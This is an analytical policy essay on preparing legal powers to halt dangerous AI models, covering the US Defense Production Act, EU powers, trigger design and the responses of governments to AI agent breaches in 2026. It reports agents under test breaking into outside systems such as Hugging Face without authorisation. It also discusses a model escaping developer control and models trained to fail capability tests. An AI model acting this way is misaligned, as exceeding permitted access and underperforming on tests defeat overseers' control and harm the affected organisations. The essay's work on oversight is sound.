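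The proposed committee would be small, include members from both houses of Congress and last for two years. Its staff would know the subject and be able to examine confidential material from AI companies. Marsh wants a new committee because the existing ones are large, overworked and short of members who follow AGI closely. Creating one needs only votes in Congress, but other committees stand to lose influence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that, after the Democrats won both houses in November 2026, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Zegart found the same kind of resistance among the rival intelligence services of 1947.

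Winter, Bullock and Marsh all want a reserve of outside experts the government could call on in an emergency. Marsh notes that the Defense Production Act already provides for an executive reserve. Recruiting will be difficult because government salaries are far below those at AI companies. Marsh also warns against hiring only people who share the administration's politics. The people who best understand a dangerous model may work for its developer or a competitor, so the government needs to settle their clearances and conflicts of interest beforehand. Nobody will have time to do it in the first week of an emergency.

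A dormant power to halt or restrict AI should cover cloud companies as well as developers, since a developer may have lost control of the model. It should allow steps as small as suspending one customer's account and as large as closing a whole data centre. Marsh is wary of a related power, a law letting the government take control of the country's computing power and centralise it. Such a law could help the United States race ahead of China, and China might respond to it as a threat. A power that can only stop or limit computing would be less alarming.

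### Stopping a model under American law

No federal statute plainly authorises American officials to order a company to stop running a model in a domestic data centre, even if they learn that the model is dangerous and its developer refuses to switch it off. In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration could not even require developers to submit models for testing. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the president's executive order of 2 June made testing voluntary and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

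Officials would therefore turn to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for the sake of national defence.

| Power in the Act | Possible use against a dangerous model | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| Put government orders first | Buy up the computing time that the model needs | Well established for ordinary purchases |
| Make a company accept a contract | Require the developer to help contain the model | Disputed if the company does not already sell that service |
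| Allocate materials, services and facilities | Deny the developer the use of data centres | Very broad wording, barely used since the Korean War |
| Demand information | Find out what the model can do and where copies are running | Used for AI in 2023, over some objections |
| Approve voluntary agreements between companies | Let competitors plan a joint shutdown without breaking antitrust law | In use for weapons production, but slow to arrange |

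The main disagreement is over allocation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, examined the Act after the Pentagon threatened to use it to obtain an AI company's model on the Pentagon's terms. The president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence, and Rozenshtein thinks this language arguably favoured the government in that dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading might let the government take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice without approval from Congress or the courts.

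On the other side, Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who thinks the Act would have to be clearer before the government could require companies to supply products they do not ordinarily make. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of sweeping powers based on vague wording, and recently struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground.

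A halt is the opposite of what the Pentagon wanted, and it may fit the Act less well because Congress wrote the law to get things produced. The government could argue that it was moving scarce computers from a dangerous use to a military one. A judge might accept this if the armed forces needed the computers, but would probably see it as a pretext if the computers stood idle.

In a real emergency, the government might achieve its aim even with a weak legal case. Rozenshtein expects a company to obey under protest, because refusal is a crime, and to ask a court to suspend the order, which can take only a few days. If the model is off for those days, officials may have time to contain it. President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in April 1952 is a precedent. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to seize them, but by then the government had held the mills for most of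 two months. If the developer refused to obey, though, the maximum penalty under the Act's main provisions would be a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

Voluntary agreements would be a safer legal basis, but only if they were already in place. A Pentagon official said in June 2026 that he had been working since about September 2025 to launch one for the defence industry, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. An agreement among cloud companies to cut off a dangerous model would be a good option to prepare before a crisis.

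The Act's main powers are also temporary. Congress extended their expiry date from 30 September 2026 to only 11 December, in a stopgap spending law described in ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. As with the emergency currency in 1914, the government's best available power could depend on a deadline Congress had set for unrelated reasons.

### The European Commission's powers

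The European Union has written such powers into ordinary law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It can demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of scientists can alert it to a suspected "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

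If an evaluation gives serious grounds for concern about such a risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce it. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are requests under the Act, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers normally get at least ten working days to give their side before the Commission acts, though it can skip this step in urgent cases. They can also challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

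The Commission does not have to declare an emergency to use its powers, so its officials can practise on minor cases before a serious one occurs. Those powers would still be poorly suited to the model on rented computers. They apply to the company that provides the model, not to a cloud company unknowingly running a copy, and any fine would come long after the event. They also mainly cover models on the European market, and it is doubtful whether they extend to an unreleased model that has escaped from an American laboratory.

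Staffing is another weakness. Winter and Bullock report that the EU, like the United States, struggles to hire AI experts, which they blame on slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities. Britain, by contrast, has a well-staffed institute that cannot give orders.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

The Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic is a recent example of how officials can misuse emergency powers. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to drop its contractual bans on using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the law to help officials "extort American companies" (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026).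 The administration then apparently dropped that threat and declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. An analysis in Lawfare found that this declaration went beyond the relevant statute.

Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their programme because of this danger. They admit the dilemma is real, since a government facing a true emergency might need to do what the Pentagon threatened, such as forcing a company to change a model.

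Powers also tend to spread to new purposes. In a Cato Institute essay, *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) describes how presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries by defining national defence ever more broadly. In October 2026 the Act's funds were going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Subsidies are less threatening than orders, but both depend on what a president counts as national defence.

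Presidents seldom give up emergency powers. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. Congress intended to end such emergencies by a majority vote of both houses, but the Supreme Court ruled out such votes in 1983. To end an emergency, Congress now needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

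The usual way to limit emergency measures is to have them expire unless legislators approve them. The law professor Bruce Ackerman would let a president act alone for a week or two, then require Congress to approve each two-month extension, first by a simple majority, then by 60, 70 and finally 80 per cent. For AI, these limits should apply to each order to halt a model. If the power to issue such orders also expired, it might not be available in the next crisis.

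Courts can review an order to halt quickly if the law requires it. The law could let the halt take effect at once, require the government to show its evidence to a judge within a few days, in private if necessary, and entitle the company to compensation if the evidence was poor. Leaving out court review could make the law harder to pass. In the 2008 bank rescue, the Treasury's attempt to exclude the courts helped turn legislators against its first draft.

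Limiting the power to stopping or restricting a model would also help. An official could not then use it to make a company supply its model or remove safeguards, which is what Hegseth wanted. A president could still halt a critic's model and leave a friend's running, so the law might require a technical finding from the safety institute first. How well that works depends on the institute's independence. One reader of Bullock's article pointed out that in June 2026 the Supreme Court had let presidents dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, long one of the more independent American regulators. An institute inside the Commerce Department has even less protection from a president.

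Strict safeguards can also fail when a government uses a less restrictive law instead, as Britain's did in 2020. The Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 gives ministers very broad emergency powers, but their regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after thirty days in any case. For Covid-19, ministers used an older public health law, which let them impose the first lockdown weeks before Parliament voted on it. A president could similarly bypass a carefully limited power to halt AI if the Defense Production Act could still be used for that purpose. Congress would have to make the new law the only legal basis for a compulsory halt, and a president would probably resist that clause more than any other.

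## Triggers, custody and upkeep of a prepared option

A law that lets a minister halt a dangerous model has no effect until somebody decides that a model is dangerous enough to halt. Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers to take effect automatically when pre-defined conditions are met. They also suggest agreeing on "red lines", which are levels or types of AI risk that governments consider unacceptable. Crossing one would activate a set procedure. Somebody must still write these conditions, check whether they have been met, and revise them as AI changes.

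### Types of trigger

An event-based trigger depends on something that has happened, such as a certain number of deaths or the theft of a model. A capability-based trigger depends on what a model can do in tests, even if it has harmed nobody. A discretionary trigger leaves the decision to a named official or committee.

| Trigger | Who certifies it | How someone could game it | If it fires wrongly | If it does not fire |
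|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event-based | A regulator, using the developer's records | Report late, or deny that AI was the cause | An ordinary accident sets off an emergency | Harm continues, or a stolen model spreads |
| Capability-based | Whoever runs the tests | Choose easy tests, or train the model to fail them | A harmless model stays off the market | A dangerous model goes on sale with official approval |
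| Discretionary | A minister or committee | Lobby the decision-maker, or use a crisis as a pretext | A government abuses its power | An official who fears blame waits too long |

### What event-based triggers miss

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten incidents. The criteria called for escalation in five cases, an alert in two and no response in three. They worked well when a sudden, severe event had a clear AI cause, as when hackers linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage in several countries. The exercise also revealed kinds of incident that the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, would probably miss.

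Both laws usually require harm before a developer has to report anything. By the team's reading, California counts the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer might discover the theft within hours, but the harm would come later, on computers the developer cannot see. Public health has a better rule, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization (WHO). Gomez and colleagues would treat three AI events the same way: a model helping someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of weights, and a developer's loss of control. The model on rented computers would then set off the trigger before it hurt anyone.

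The laws also assess incidents one at a time. Each sexualised image that people made with Grok might score as moderate, but the combined harm was severe, with about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. EU financial rules avoid this problem by making firms add together computer failures that share a cause.

A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument, but it can be too high. California's law sets one at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both figures. The EU's financial rules use several lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption. A threshold can also track the wrong quantity. The International Energy Agency's oil-sharing system required a 7 per cent shortfall in supply before it could be activated. In 1979 the group's shortfall stayed below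 that level while the price of oil more than doubled.

Other harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has reported that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An emergency procedure triggered by the mere presence of such harm would never end. Gomez and colleagues would instead look for an unusual rise, as banks do with fraud losses. They acknowledge that this needs agreed categories of harm and long-term data, which do not yet exist.

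The team tested its own criteria on only ten incidents, so the exercise is better evidence of gaps in the laws than of the quality of the criteria. But a larger test would probably still find that the developer usually sees the danger first and has the least incentive to report it. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) therefore makes any trigger conditional on governments knowing who has which data at each stage of an incident. Without a legal duty to report, an event-based trigger would depend on the company at fault reporting voluntarily.

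### Capability thresholds and tipping points

Capability-based triggers can start a response before any harm occurs. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes them for China's emergency response system. Developers would announce how they will test for dangerous capabilities, which results would require a stronger response, and what security measures they will then apply. Leading AI companies have made similar voluntary promises, known as if-then commitments. Mengesha and colleagues see an advantage in deciding who will act and how without having to predict when. They also point out that developers' thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

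Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits because they prevent disputes over wording. Their precedent is a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The number was clear, but the American and Soviet governments argued for years about how to measure a test's yield from a distance, and the treaty took effect only in 1990. It will probably be harder to measure how dangerous an AI model is.

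Even with perfect tests, nobody would know how capable a model must be before disaster becomes likely. Climate negotiators have a similar problem, since warming may pass a tipping point whose location is uncertain. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) used a game with 500 students in Germany to study how this uncertainty affects cooperation.

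The students played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on chips for a common pot, with ten chips available at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid every player 5 cents. If the pot ended below a threshold, each player lost €15, which came partly out of a separate €20 that nobody could spend on chips. Players first announced a nonbinding group target and a nonbinding personal pledge, then decided once how many chips to buy.

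There were five versions of the game, with ten groups in each. In one, the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the others, a computerised wheel picked it at random from a range centred on 150 after everyone had decided.

The theory predicts that cooperation will collapse once the range is too wide. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. If the range is W chips wide and the pot is already inside it, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/W, which is worth €15/W to the buyer. The purchase pays only if 15/W is at least 0.95, so W must be at most about 15.8. A player who expects the others to do their share does best to do hers if the range is narrower than this, but gains by holding back if it is wider, even though the group would be better off buying enough chips to be safe.

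| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Average chips in the pot | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 77.2 | 18% |

The collapse came between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. With the range of 10, all but six groups were certain to avoid disaster, and those six each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. With the range of 100, only one group had any chance of avoiding it, at 7 per cent. An earlier paper on the same game, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect.

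If uncertainty is the problem, better warning might solve it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people in groups of six who contributed money over ten rounds. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

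| What the group knew | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | 61% |

The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement from 42 to 61 per cent could be due to chance.

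These experiments suggest that a shared fear of an unknown danger point will not sustain an AI agreement. If experts place that point anywhere between today's models and those of 2040, each developer can believe that its next model is probably safe. Somewhat better tests might not change this, since moderately reducing uncertainty did not help in either experiment. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is very uncertain, countries need to punish one another for going too far, as the Montreal Protocol does with trade restrictions. An AI agreement could likewise set a limit well short of the likely danger point and penalise anyone who crosses it, regardless of where the danger actually begins.

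The figure of 15.8 chips has no equivalent in AI policy, and governments differ from students in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. The students were anonymous, had equal resources and could not punish anyone. Governments deal with each other for decades, and two of them control most of the computing power, which should make cooperation easier. But every student knew the odds and the size of the loss, while some governments doubt that there is a danger point at all. A generous player in the game could also make up for a selfish one, whereas restraint by all other developers may not prevent a catastrophe if a single developer's model is enough to cause it.

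### Combining triggers

If officials have discretion over when to trigger an option, nobody has to define the emergency beforehand, but the officials may hesitate. The WHO declared the West African Ebola outbreak an international emergency in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea had reported it. An automatic trigger can be worse. Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. The WHO's definition depended on how far a virus had spread, regardless of how severe the disease was. The disease was fairly mild, governments were left with millions of unused doses, and critics accused the WHO's advisers of being too close to the manufacturers. A later review found no evidence of wrongdoing, but the accusations damaged the organisation. Whoever certifies an AI emergency should expect similar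 accusations.

A mixed design reduces both risks by making minor, reversible steps automatic and requiring a decision for the rest. For example, when a developer reports stolen weights, the law could immediately require it and its cloud suppliers to preserve their records and alert the named contacts in other governments. A minister would then have 24 hours to order a halt or give written reasons for refusing. If she did neither, the decision would pass to a named deputy. The safety institute should also be able to start this process, in case the developer doesn't report the theft.

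### Who should keep the option

A ministry has the best access to decision-makers, classified information and the people who would carry out the plan. But other countries will read a ministry's draft as a national bargaining position, and the next government may shelve it.

An international secretariat looks more neutral than a coalition of states and can maintain a text for years, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did with the guidelines that became the 1986 conventions, but it cannot campaign for the text against the wishes of powerful members. A coalition can do so, as the North American sponsors of the Kigali draft did. But it cannot claim to speak for everyone, and a draft sponsored by US allies would be harder to sell to China.

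Research institutes can publish ideas that no official could propose, but they have little access and often have strong views. They may also lose interest, and MacAskill's treaty for a joint AGI project already needs a new custodian to correct its voting rules.

Developers have the most technical knowledge and plenty of staff, but OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has capabilities no private company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and expertise in weapons of mass destruction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal, found that it specifies how to override state laws in far more detail than it specifies thresholds, methods of measurement or the bodies that would assess models. This is unsurprising, since overriding state laws would free the company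 from state rules. Such line-by-line criticism makes a company's draft much more useful to a government.

A commission that includes legislators may be the best compromise for national law. gabsherm describes the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack of American government networks became public in 2020. The government carried out roughly 80 per cent of the recommendations over the following five years. Members of Congress sat on the commission alongside officials and outside experts, so some of the people who wrote the proposals could also vote for them. A commission on halting AI models would have a harder time, because cyber defence had few organised opponents.

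It may be wise to have one group keep the text and another advocate for it. A safety institute that campaigned for its own emergency powers would find it harder to persuade a court that its technical findings were impartial.

### Upkeep

A finished design goes out of date quickly. If training methods improve at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a developer who stays within a fixed limit on computation can do about a third more with it after only three months. People also change jobs, and a phone number from last year may reach nobody. A possible routine would be:

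| Interval | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Call the people named in the plan and their deputies, sometimes at night | A list on which every number works |
| Every three months | Compare the scope and thresholds with what the newest models can do | A dated decision to keep or change each one |
| Every six months | Hold a tabletop exercise, in which the people responsible talk through an unfolding scenario | A list of faults, each with an owner and a deadline |
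| Every six months | Rewrite the two-page briefing and the draft order | Papers that a new minister could use the same night |
| Yearly | Ask hostile outsiders to attack the design | A written reply to their criticisms |

Nobody has tested whether these are the right intervals. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments also hold a review whenever they reach a signpost agreed in advance. These signposts could include a major model release or a serious incident.

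Gomez and colleagues' method would work as an inexpensive exercise. Participants take a real incident and ask whether the trigger would have fired, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then change one detail, such as the number of countries affected, and ask again. Exercises are useful only if somebody acts on the results. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, but by June 2020 it had fully acted on only 8 of the 22 lessons.

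Advocates can prepare in a similar way. For an event in early 2026, an AI policy worker wrote a memo about a coming "February 2020" moment, when AI would suddenly become the most important political issue. The memo advises every AI organisation to pick the one to three crises it considers most likely, write a checklist of specific tasks for each, and update it twice a year. Each organisation should also work out what it will wish it had done beforehand, such as getting to know the staff of the officials who would take part in the decisions. The author admits to not having finished such a plan, and warns that one organisation wrongly raising the alarm could discredit everyone else.

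The author later posted the memo online and added that some people had found planning inspired by it very helpful in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This anecdote is secondhand, the people are unnamed, and the post does not describe what they did differently. Anyone who found the checklist useless also had less reason to tell its author.

### The legitimacy objection

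A more basic objection is that a few specialists write these designs in calm periods and a frightened legislature adopts them before most people have heard of them. The public has no real say, and neither do poorer countries, which may have to live with rules that a few rich ones wrote. Defenders of preparation usually reply, correctly, that without it even fewer people would write the rules, over a weekend. But that makes preparation only the lesser evil, because the people bound by the rules still have not agreed to them.

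Open drafting is the easiest remedy. A government publishes the text, invites comments and answers them, which takes months but doesn't delay the response once a crisis begins. The drawback is that opponents can organise early. Some operational details, such as how inspectors would detect a hidden data centre, would still have to stay secret.

Including poorer countries from the start takes longer because they may ask for money, technology or later deadlines, as developing countries did in the Kigali negotiations. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the UN Global Dialogue could host informal talks like those that accompanied the Kigali negotiations. A government that took part would already have seen the text before the emergency.

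Ratification gives national legislatures a vote after their governments have signed, but it can take years. States can shorten the wait by applying a treaty provisionally from the day they sign, as the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents allowed. Legislators may then feel they are voting on something already settled.

A sunset clause does not delay adoption, since it only requires legislators or governments to decide again later. Romano wanted emergency laws to expire by default for this reason. However, the second decision can be a formality. The PATRIOT Act set an expiry date for sixteen of its surveillance provisions, and in 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent.

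A treaty's expiry date can also be too far away. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 as perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on frontier AI. That treaty was to run for fifteen years and could be extended by five, and a party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The Soviet Union collapsed long before the fifteen years ended. AI could change as much in two or three years, so an agreement on it needs a much earlier review. Six months' notice may also be too short, because a country could use that time to prepare a large training run.

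The 1908 currency law nearly expired just before it was needed. This is a reason to put sunset clauses on emergency orders and new bodies, but to be more careful about putting them on dormant powers. Where a power must have an end date, the law could extend it automatically for ninety days if the conditions for using it have already been met.

### A checklist for readiness

An official who has to judge whether an option is ready could ask its custodian these questions:

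- What activates it, and must somebody be hurt first?
- Who certifies that the condition holds, using whose data, and who decides if that person does nothing?
- If the alarm is false, who can cancel the measures, and how quickly?
- What does the custodian stand to gain from the design?
- When did somebody last compare it with the newest models?
- What went wrong in the last exercise, and has anyone fixed it?
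- Could a minister understand the briefing in ten minutes and sign the attached order tonight?
- Which of the countries, companies and public groups affected have read the text and replied?
- When does it expire, and what happens if that day falls in an emergency?

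## How governments responded to the AI agent breaches of 2026

In the second half of 2026, governments had a chance to use whatever they had prepared. AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real outside systems without authorisation, including those of Hugging Face in July. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health statistics portal. An Australian review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data.

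The breaches fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well, since they were sudden and public and had identifiable victims. They were also mild, with no reported deaths or injuries and damage that was probably far below the thresholds in California's law. They therefore test how governments use a small policy window, and governments might respond differently to a catastrophe. Politicians did notice the breaches. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September, up from three in 2017, although much of that increase would have happened without any breach.

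### The G20 text against new regulators

The United States was the first to have a text ready. On 1 September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. The next day, G20 technology ministers meeting in North Carolina unanimously endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American document. The principles recommend separate rules for each sector, closer work with companies on vetting new technology, and no new regulatory bodies for AI (Eastland, *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*). They are non-binding, and G20 leaders were due to adopt them formally in Florida in December.

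China, Russia and the European Union endorsed the American framework for more flexible AI rules at the G20 meeting. But the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, also mentioned the recent wave of AI attacks and called for close international coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for international standards and oversight at the meeting, as InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports.

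The Carolina Principles had a complete text, a powerful sponsor, an existing forum and a date for adoption, which made them very well prepared by the standards of earlier cases. Their purpose was to discourage new institutions. Birkland found that some groups respond to an event by containing the issue, and this applies to governments too. Opponents of new bodies can also prepare drafts in advance, although people who write about prepared options mostly have designs for new bodies in mind.

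### The leaders' call

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page statement at the United Nations. The original list of signatories, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 names. They are the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and 21 leaders from 20 countries, two of them from Finland. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. In the press, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, while others counted 22 countries.

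The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Without the United States and China, the signatories together have at most a tenth of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. They have other sources of influence. The Netherlands makes the machines that produce advanced chips, and AI companies want access to the European Union's market.

The leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. Only a law can make testing mandatory for all companies, and the signatories don't promise to pass one. They also ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise, which the signatories could have begun doing among themselves the same day.

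The third request is for UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It does not specify which capabilities would count, who would test for them, whether developers would have to cooperate, or what states could do once they had met. "Enable verification" might mean sending inspectors into data centres or publishing a guide to good testing. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate all of this.

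The text may have had to be vague for Germany, Kazakhstan and Singapore to all sign it within weeks, but earlier work could have supplied some of the missing detail.

The UN already had an outline of such an institution. Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in 2023 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). In its 2024 final report, the body said that states might need an institution with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious, but it did not recommend an international AI agency at that stage. The leaders' version is similar but has no enforcement powers.

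A candidate for the first threshold also existed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the signatories, which include the United States, Britain and nine of the countries that signed the 2026 call. Those nine could have proposed this threshold again, but they would still have needed to decide which test result counts as meaningful help. Officials have been discussing that question since Seoul without settling it.

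WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed the call and repeated its wording about an institution. The call stayed open, but its text did not become more specific. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed it, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye had endorsed the Carolina Principles less than three weeks earlier, which is also awkward. They could reply that the principles concern domestic regulators and that the call only asks states to explore an international regulator, but an American diplomat arguing against the proposed institution could still quote a document that these governments had approved.

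### The Security Council briefing

Two days after the call, the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Yoshua Bengio, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all spoke, and so did Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company the agents had attacked. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises several of their proposals:

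- Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and international agreements promoting AI that is safe by design.
- Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities, fast reporting and classification of incidents, and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share threats.
- Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that let states assess frontier models.

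Incident reporting appears in two of the three lists and in the leaders' call, so it was probably the easiest function to start with. Governments had already planned it when they founded the network of AI safety institutes in 2024. The UK government announced then that the network's members would share information about models and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". The network had since moved towards technical work on measurement, and in 2026 the governments that founded it were again hearing calls for a definition of an incident.

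The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covers Amodei's example, because it prohibits developing biological weapons by any method. A new agreement on AI would add little unless it provided the inspections that the convention lacks.

The briefing put these ideas before the five permanent members of the Security Council, any of whom can veto a resolution, but it did not create an obligation. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group.

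### The American–Chinese dialogue

The Trump administration was more open to dealing with China directly. American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade before President Xi's September visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the administration's preferred term for advanced AI, and a channel for the two countries to warn each other of incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November.

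The channel resembles a Cold War arrangement. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might lead to the unexplained detonation of a nuclear weapon, and improved the hotline they had set up in 1963. The channel also resembles the diplomatic back-channels that Wilkinson and colleagues recommended in March. No published source shows that officials used either model, but a warning line between rivals is a familiar idea that needs no new organisation or inspectors.

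The channel was a familiar idea, but it was not ready to use. In November, about seven weeks after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two countries were establishing. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, which covers his remarks before travelling to China, lists his other aims for the dialogue as preventing misunderstandings, exchanging good practice in testing models and keeping human judgement in control. The two countries still had to settle what counts as an incident, which office receives the warning and how much a developer's government must reveal, and neither had published answers.

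Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. The Chinese news agency's account, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), mentioned only keeping AI under human control. Also on 19 November, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to ABP Live's *APEC Summit*. He, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that covered nuclear risks, oil and UN reform. The Associated Press summary in La Nación's *Takeaways from the historic summit between Trump, Xi and Putin* does not list AI among the declaration's subjects.

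The dialogue is the only measure of the autumn that is specifically about AI risk and includes the two countries with most of the computing power. That makes it more important than its modest form suggests, but it would be of little help if a model were found on computers in a third country such as Brazil.

### Prohibition bills and a voluntary accord

National responses ranged from a proposed complete ban to a voluntary promise. A bill to prohibit superintelligence came before the British Parliament on 8 September. The government's AI update, published the day before, listed no bill on frontier AI, and bills without government support rarely become law. American legislators have also proposed a prohibition. Once published, such a bill gives legislators clauses to amend, which the international statements did not. A British ban could bind Google DeepMind's work in London but would not stop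 its competitors in California or China. MIRI had drafted an international counterpart the year before, but no government is known to have sponsored it.

In Washington, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

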